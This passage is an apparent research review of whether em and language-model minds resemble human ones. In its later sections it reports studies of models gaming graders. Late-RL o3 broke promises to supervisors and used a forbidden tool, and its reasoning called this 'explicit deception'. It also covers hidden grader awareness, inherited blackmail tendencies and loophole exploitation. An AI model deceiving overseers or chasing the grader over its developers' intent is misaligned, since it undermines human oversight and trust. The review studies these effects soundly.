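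*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives running costs that make such a workforce look distant. One em would need about 20,000 H100 AI chips and cost roughly $40,000 an hour to run, so its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled person's. By the memo's forecast, all the AI chips in existence at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 ems. Current connections between chips would limit these ems to about five times human speed. Hardware may be far cheaper by the time anyone can scan a human brain, but Shulman's feedback would start only after costs had fallen greatly.

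Hanson separately objected that a project using its own ems for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, so they are not as cheap as they seem. Shulman replied that a project with the only cost-effective design would get far more from its research spending than its rivals could. This dispute matters more for whether one project gains a large lead than for how soon minds become unlike ours, since many competing companies could change em minds as quickly as a single one.

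### New AI built by ems, and AI built from parts of brains

Even if nobody could improve an em much, ems might build a different kind of AI. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a researcher who studies for a century in eight hours, then splits into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether the copies could fail to write a superhuman AI within a month. In that month they would do about 83 million years of work. Hanson said that his scenario assumed no other form of machine intelligence, and he left the question for later posts. His later arguments about the cost of fast ems and the diminishing returns to research make a month look too short, but they don't show that the copies would never succeed.

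Bostrom called the shift from ems to AI a "second transition" and warned that it would carry its own risk even if the arrival of ems went well. He thought AI would ultimately be the more powerful form of machine intelligence. Ems might surpass biological humans in speed and numbers, but an AI could more easily combine all the available computing power into one giant mind.

Ems with human values would have as much reason as we do to fear an AI with different values, and so a reason not to build one. A commenter on Hanson's post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* similarly argued that an AI would not build a better version of itself if it couldn't ensure that the new one shared its goals. But this restraint works for ems only if nearly all of them show it, because in a competitive economy one clan that expected to profit from the new AI could build it and expose everyone to the risk.

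Engineers could also copy only the useful parts of a brain, which would give them neuromorphic AI. For example, a company that wants a machine to recognise faulty parts on a conveyor belt doesn't need it to have a person's childhood memories. The company could study how a running em sees by recording every simulated cell and repeating each experiment from the same starting point, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain. It could then build a machine that uses only the em's methods of seeing.

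Eth (2017) compares neuromorphic AI with emulation and with AI designed from scratch. He reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch. It would also lack the main safety advantage of an emulation, which is that it starts with the values of a particular person.

Research on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI before anyone completed an em, as Bostrom expected. The 2026 memo estimates that this effect is currently small. Spending $100 million on emulation before other human-level AI exists would, by its estimate, bring that AI forward by about a day, mainly because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI. Working ems would probably contribute much more, since researchers could examine them in complete detail.

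### Copies that stay loyal

Shulman thought a careful project could stop its ems from drifting. In the comments on Hanson's scenario, he described a country that scans only people of known ability and loyalty, then tests copies of them exhaustively, if necessary until the copies break down. It regularly replaces working copies with fresh ones from saved files. When researchers want to change an em, earlier versions of that em check how the change affects its motives.

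Hanson doubted that this would work. He argued that a project run for profit would choose people for their sanity and skills, and that few such people are fanatically loyal. He reminded Shulman that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that governments would probably take over any project this powerful and choose people for their loyalty. He added that the copies would know they had to stay united for a time to prevent ruthless competition.

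Shulman developed the idea in his 2010 paper, where he calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members are willing to die for its shared aims. An em could work briefly and then accept deletion before its values had time to change. Shulman thought some people already have views that would make this acceptable to them. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere.

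In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that frequent resets would make ems less innovative. If one copy of an em spends a year designing chips and another spends it negotiating contracts, they will learn different skills, and there may be no easy way to merge those skills into one mind. A company that keeps resetting to a single version would have to use the best all-rounder, who may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also argued that evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits of cooperation more cheaply.

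Shulman partly anticipates the problem of lost learning. A project could train an em for a long job, save it again and make its copies from the new version. But every new version has lived longer and may want slightly different things. If each one only has to satisfy the version before it, small changes can add up over a long chain without any version failing its test. The original could judge every version instead, but it might not understand the work of an em that had studied for another 200 years.

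Employers could test the loyalty of ems much better than they can test that of workers today. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson himself expects ems to agree to spend time in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. An em with an unusual chance to steal would suspect a test and behave especially well. This helps Shulman's case, because the copies could remain reliable even if their private wishes had drifted. The tests would fail if an em found a sure way to tell them from real opportunities.

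Hanson's objections are strongest for an entire economy, which needs many kinds of specialist. A small group that only wants to stay in power can accept less innovation in exchange for loyalty. Shulman thought identical police and officials could maintain a permanent dictatorship, but could also enforce rules against reckless changes to em minds. He expected that without such rules, competition would force ems to adopt any change that raised productivity, even at the risk of insanity or different values. He suggested choosing and testing the first ems carefully, so that those enforcing the rules would be benevolent.

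### How long the near-human period would have to last

Hanson expected the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaced it. He also expected a typical em to run a thousand times as fast as a biological human, so typical ems would experience the era as one or two thousand years. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 12 to 24 times in that year or two.

Unlikely events also happen sooner in calendar time when minds run faster. Caplan's warning on Econlib about small risks of em violence therefore applies to the invention of stranger minds too. If there is a 1% chance in each subjective decade that someone builds them, the chance that nobody has is 37% after a thousand subjective years and 13% after two thousand. If ems run a thousand times faster than humans, a near-human period that seems stable to them could easily end within two calendar years.

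Hanson's forecasts about clans, cities and careers could come true only if businesses had enough time to reorganise around ems. If Shulman's researchers built a superhuman AI in a month, the economy might have doubled only once, and most of the society in *The Age of Em* would never develop. Even two years would give biological humans little time to negotiate a treaty or rewrite property law, so they would have to settle most of the rules before the first em went on sale.

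People who hope that ems would pass on human values might need much less time. They care most about who designs the next kind of mind, and how carefully. Six months of cautious work by ems who cared about the result could serve that hope better than a thousand subjective years of unrestrained competition. Saved copies could also extend human influence beyond this period. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that emulation would allow people to preserve entire human minds and ask them about future choices. An em from the first year could advise much later and stranger minds, as long as those minds were willing to run it and take its advice.

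Hanson is less concerned about how quickly the period ends. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that we should accept changes in the values of digital minds if they are about as large as the changes biological humans would have made on their own, even if they happen much sooner. By this standard, a thousand years of cultural change would be no worse if it happened in one year. But over the past thousand years, people changed their religions, laws and work while keeping almost the same brains. Ems would be comparable only as long as no one could do more than tweak them.

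## How close language models are to human minds

Companies built advanced AI by training large language models, not by scanning brains. A large language model starts with random connection strengths, so whatever it shares with us has to come from its training. Its origin is therefore human in a looser sense than a brain emulation's, and we have to check separately how closely its workings, its behaviour and its values resemble ours.

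### What each stage of training takes from people

In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the piece that followed. Suppose that 70% of people who write "I got your letter and I was" continue with "sorry" and 30% with "glad". The average penalty is lowest when the model gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match the full distribution of what people write, including mistakes, and to infer from the earlier text what sort of person is writing. It doesn't give the model a body, a childhood, or anything else that people never put into words.

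Developers then turn this predictor into a useful product in a stage called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps predicting text, but the text now shows an assistant answering well. Preference training makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a program trained on people's choices, rate more highly. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, determines the reward.

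| Stage | What people supply | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Most of the text, with its concepts, manners and errors | The network's design and learning rule, and some text by other models |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The idea of the assistant and some of its answers | Answers that other models wrote |
| Preference training | Judgements of which answer is better | The model's guess at what earns a good judgement |
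| RL with verifiable rewards | Many of the tasks and checks | The model's own ways of passing |

The balance between these stages has shifted. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that researchers mostly added more web text until 2023, then chose it more carefully, and later built environments for reinforcement learning. People now contribute more by setting tests and relatively less by writing text.

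A reward works differently from a prediction penalty. If a grader rewards only "sorry", the best policy is to say it every time, whatever people usually write. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments in which models at first split their choices between options in much the same proportions as their training text. Rewarding good outcomes then made them decisive, and on new problems it closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy.

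The starting habits still limited what RL could find, because a model can only be rewarded for things it tries, and at first it mostly tries things it has read about. In one set of problems, the model could keep trying a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When the training text showed the switch in one decision out of 23, the model learned to use the hammer in nine runs out of ten. When the text showed the switch more rarely, RL reduced the model's already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half.

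### Cannell's general learner

In 2015, before language models of this kind existed, Jacob Cannell gave a reason to expect human-like AI without emulation. He favoured the theory that the brain is a general learner, which starts with learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns nearly everything else. The rival theory was that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised mechanisms for tasks such as recognising faces or detecting cheats.

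Cannell's best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted ferrets' visual pathways to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that region developed feature detectors like those in visual cortex. Some blind people use their "visual" cortex to navigate by echoes. Cannell argued that if experience shapes the brain this much, most of what defines an adult mind is learned software. He concluded that engineers who built a general learner and trained it on similar data would get a similar mind by default.

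Cannell thought recent progress supported Hanson's side of the foom debate, but he disagreed with Hanson's view that the brain is full of modules that evolution had honed. He also expected AI based on neural networks to arrive before ems.

One reader objected that specialised regions sit in much the same places in different people, and even different species, and that rewired regions work less well than the originals. Cannell replied that location might explain the consistency, since visual cortex is the part closest to the visual input, and that crude surgery could explain the poorer performance. The success of general-purpose networks since then shows that a machine can learn most of its abilities, but not that human brains do the same.

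The argument also depends on what counts as similar data. Cannell wrote that a general learner would become something like a human mind if it learned about the real world from inside something like a human body. A language model learns from documents, so by his reasoning its mind should be shaped by what people write down, with gaps where they have no reason to write, such as how to shift your weight when you carry a full bucket. His reasoning gives even less basis for predicting the model's goals, because he counted the reward system among the few things innate in people, and a language model's rewards come from a company's graders.

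### Predicting what people choose

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely a language model can match human behaviour. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote them all as plain text. The topics included gambling, memory, learning and planning. The researchers then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added adjustable connections amounting to 0.15% of its parameters. They trained these connections for about five days on one chip to predict each participant's next choice.

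The table converts the team's average log-likelihoods into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
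| Gambling task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | None available |

Llama, which Meta had pretrained on ordinary text, predicted people's behaviour about as well as the specialised models did before any training on these data. It had already learned much of the pattern in human behaviour, and the small adjustment that produced Centaur brought out more of it.

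Predicting one choice at a time is fairly easy, because the model is given everything the participant has done so far. The team therefore also ran Centaur through some experiments by itself, using its own earlier choices as input. In a gambling task, it explored uncertain options about as much as people do. In a planning task, its runs showed the same mixture of strategies as a human population, instead of one average strategy.

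Centaur predicted people's answers to logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, but it may not have learned much about how people go wrong in logic. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept all five, treating them as equally likely would have given the answer a person chose a probability of 20%, slightly more than Centaur gave it.

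The paper on Centaur appeared in Nature in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, and its title drew criticism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it specifies no mechanism by which people think. The same method could fit data from any source, human or not, so a good fit does not show that the model works as we do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts people's behaviour remarkably well, but also raises theoretical concerns. A person can hold only a few items in mind, while a language model can access every word of a long prompt, so the two may make similar choices on some tasks but differ on one that requires remembering a list of 50 numbers.

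These are good objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. They weaken less the claim that language models can behave like people, at least in experiments that fit on a page. But Centaur was trained to imitate participants, including their mistakes. Companies train their assistants to answer correctly, so an assistant may behave less like a person than its underlying network could.

### What happens inside

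Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people, who had each made 300 choices in the scanner. They tested how well the model's activity predicted the activity in each brain region at the same point in the task. Centaur predicted it better than Llama did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data, and a traditional cognitive model did much worse.

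This shows that the model tracks some of the same things as the brain, such as which option has just produced a reward. It is weaker evidence that the two use the same process. A mercury thermometer and a digital one give the same reading because both respond to temperature, even though they have almost no parts in common.

Researchers can also check whether people would recognise a network's concepts. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined neurons in an open model, Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts. Many researchers had expected far more mixing. If Cammarata is right, these models are less foreign inside than they seemed, and Yudkowsky's picture of AIs that each think about apples in a private language seems a poorer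 fit for models that learned from the same writing. Africa notes that this is still a working hypothesis. People may also be able to describe a neuron's job even if no part of a human brain does that job in the same way.

A language model's explanation of how it did a task can differ from how it actually did it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people's accounts of arithmetic, but it had learned the method it used by being trained to produce correct answers.

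People also misdescribe how they reach conclusions, so a model that does the same is not necessarily inhuman. But its human-sounding account of its reasoning is poor evidence that it reasons like a human. More worrying cases concern what a model is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning increased over training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed what the model did and lowered its reward, which shows that the representation was affecting its behaviour.

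RL may nevertheless leave most of a network as it was. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the single most important component of the change in a model's connection strengths recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. This suggests that RL mostly redirects abilities built in pretraining. But a simple change can still matter a great deal, and the study measured performance, so it doesn't show what happened to the model's goals.

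### Characters learned from text

The strongest evidence that language models inherit something like human values is how their traits go together. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if pretraining taught the model about many kinds of people, and fine-tuning led it to act like the kind who would sabotage a customer's software. If the model had only picked up a bad programming habit, its behavior in other conversations would be hard to explain.

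Anthropic calls this idea the persona selection model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) explains that it treats training as if it were an inference about what sort of assistant would give the answers in the examples. On this view, models learn values in the combinations found in people. A developer who teaches a model to be patient with beginners also gets some general kindness, because in human writing the two tend to occur in the same people.

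The bundles don't always come from people, though. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied three odd traits in a version of the company's model Gemini: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the last two largely to the teacher model that had written Gemini's example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The tendencies had apparently passed from one model to the next through a wide range of examples, including ones where nothing looked wrong.

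Language models trained without an outside standard can develop different personas. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small model with two billion parameters score its own answers from 0 to 9, then trained it on those scores with reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts were questions about the model itself or moral dilemmas. All sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. One model identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Others became party loyalists, declared their love for the universe, wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, or said their own answers deserved full marks.

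Zhong calls this a toy project, and such a small model may be unusually easy to change. Still, the results bear on both sides of the dispute. Most of the characters are types a reader would recognise from human writing, so even unguided training stayed largely within what people had written about. But human writing contains saints, fanatics and flatterers, and did not determine which of them the model became.

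### What a grader teaches

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a value that the reward process might create. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

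The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AIs responded, so the models had no example to imitate.

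Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by using it. The team ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single RL run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
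| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing about doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. When both believed that the grader wanted honesty, the late version was the more honest of the two, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like an improvement.

The same pattern appeared for morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other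 two.

The team first checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known party. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The o3 versions also had no safety training, unlike the product OpenAI released. The results therefore show what reinforcement learning for ability can do by itself, but not how much of its effect later training corrects.

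Related experiments support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on tests followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the original models did. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models put in four games with loopholes in the rules often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

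People do these things too. Students learn what their examiner likes, and some cheat. But students also have friends, appetites and loyalties that exams did not create and cannot easily remove. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can adjust any connection in a network, including those that hold whatever the network learned about honesty from human writing.

### How a trait spreads

Researchers have begun to borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to predict which traits will survive RL. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

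Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is how strongly an answer shows a trait, w is how much training multiplies answers of that kind, and a bar marks an average. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait that selection does not cause. A trait spreads if it correlates with reward, even when nobody rewards the trait itself.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers include some reasoning about the grader, and that these answers are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If each round of training multiplies answers in proportion to how often they are right, the share that reason about the grader rises to 11.8% after one round and 81% after 20, even though the grader checks only whether answers are right. In simulations with a simple program, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that, as expected, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common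 and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, while the reward function stayed the same. It also tested the equation on small language models.

The starting level matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a batch of training strengthens a behaviour:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If there is only one alternative and the gap in reward between the two stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts needs about eight times as many batches to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. Behaviours that human text made common have a long head start. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

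The Beam developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning (RL) predicted its behaviour afterwards, but that RL could dramatically change how common a behaviour was. Their predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage in reward.

The variety of tasks may also matter. If there are 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, then each trick gets practice in only one kind. Reward-seeking, the habit of asking what the grader wants, can get practice in all of them. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking outcompete the tricks even if it starts out very rare. This requires that reward-seeking improves performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the tricks do. Readers pointed out that neither condition is certain. Arithmetic also carries over to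 many tasks without being a way of pleasing graders, and motives tied to a particular kind of task might make the best methods easier to find.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives researchers a common way to test such arguments through a formal framework for measuring the separate pressures acting on a trait. If variety does favour reward-seeking, that is a problem for developers, who vary the tasks to produce general ability. Variety could also favour better traits, such as keeping promises, which works across many tasks too if graders notice and reward it.

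Who gives the rewards may therefore matter as much as how many there are. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that must choose between finishing a task and respecting something else that people care about. Only copies that chose what was rewarded survive, and all copies face the same situation at once. If people reward finishing with probability p and the agent finishes with probability f, its long-run growth depends on

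p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. An agent whose users reward finishing in 80% of such cases, and stopping in the other 20%, does best by stopping a fifth of the time. If an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is finished, p is 1 and the agent should never stop.

The matching result depends on every copy facing the same situation. Real training averages over many separate attempts, so the agent does best by always choosing the action people reward more often. Human judges would then preserve a minority concern only if the agent could tell from the details when that concern applied. The conclusion about automatic scorers holds either way, because the reward doesn't reinforce a concern that never affects it.

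### An actor and the parts it plays

Yudkowsky doesn't think learning from human text makes a mind human. In 2023 he pointed out that predicting text is a different task from being the person who wrote it, and often a harder one. A chemist reporting an experiment only has to write down what happened, but a model predicting the report has to guess the result, so it has to learn about chemistry as well as about chemists. The task doesn't require it to use a chemist's methods or want what a chemist wants. He has also compared language models to an actor who learns to imitate every drunk in a bar without becoming drunk.

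The evidence on internal workings gives this argument some support. Claude added numbers by a different method from the one it described, and the late version of o3 could behave honestly or dishonestly depending on who it thought was marking its work. In one example that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the model promised not to use the tool, wrote in its reasoning that this was "explicit deception", and then used it.

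The same example can also support the other side. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would not know what a promise is or that breaking one is deceptive. It could not predict what people choose in a gambling experiment, and adding 0.15% more connections would not teach it to. When fine-tuning on bad code damages a language model's character, the model misbehaves in ways that people recognise. A language model is far closer to us than a random design would be in its behaviour, and probably in many of its concepts. This is strong evidence against treating the first advanced AI as a random draw.

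Understanding human concepts does not settle what a model wants, since a swindler also understands promises. The comparison with an actor matters most on this question, but it is also most doubtful here, because an actor had a life and wishes of her own before she took the part. Nobody has shown that a pretrained network has wishes apart from the characters it can produce. If it has none, the assistant character may be all there is, and the model's values are as human as that character is. Reinforcement learning could change that by rewarding the same strategy under every character the model plays. The awareness of graders that Anthropic found beneath the models' written reasoning might be an early form of such a strategy, or only another habit of the assistant character.

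### As training relies less on human text

The two views predict different things as RL and text written by models make up more of training. If human data matters most, habits from pretraining should persist because they were learned first. Models should keep making mistakes that people recognise, and developers should be able to correct bad behaviour by teaching a better character. When models change, they should mostly shift from one human type to another, as in many of Zhong's runs. Training on text written by models would make them less humanlike only slowly, since the models that wrote it learned from people. But the traits that passed from teacher to student in Gemini show that such text would also carry quirks no human writer put there.

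If Yudkowsky is right, assistants will keep sounding human because graders and customers like that, but the reasons for the assistants' behaviour will become less like ours. The difference would be clearest when human decency conflicts with reward, or when a model believes that nobody is checking, and it should grow with the amount of RL. The o3 results fit this prediction, though they come from one training run. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* predicts a mixture, in which RL on long tasks creates pressure to seek power and supervised fine-tuning can remove some of that pressure. The outcome would then depend on the order and strength of the training stages as well as the total amount of human text.

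Cannell's argument no longer supports a forecast of human-like AI once models train mostly on something other than human writing. He held that training determines what a general learner becomes, so one trained on video games becomes a video game player. By the same reasoning, a model that spends most of its training on simulated companies and automatically marked code should become less like the people whose writing it first learned from. Developers could test this by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of RL, then repeating the psychology tasks and the broken-promise experiment on each. If Cannell is right, the copies with the most RL should be worse at predicting people, unless their RL tasks also required them to understand people.
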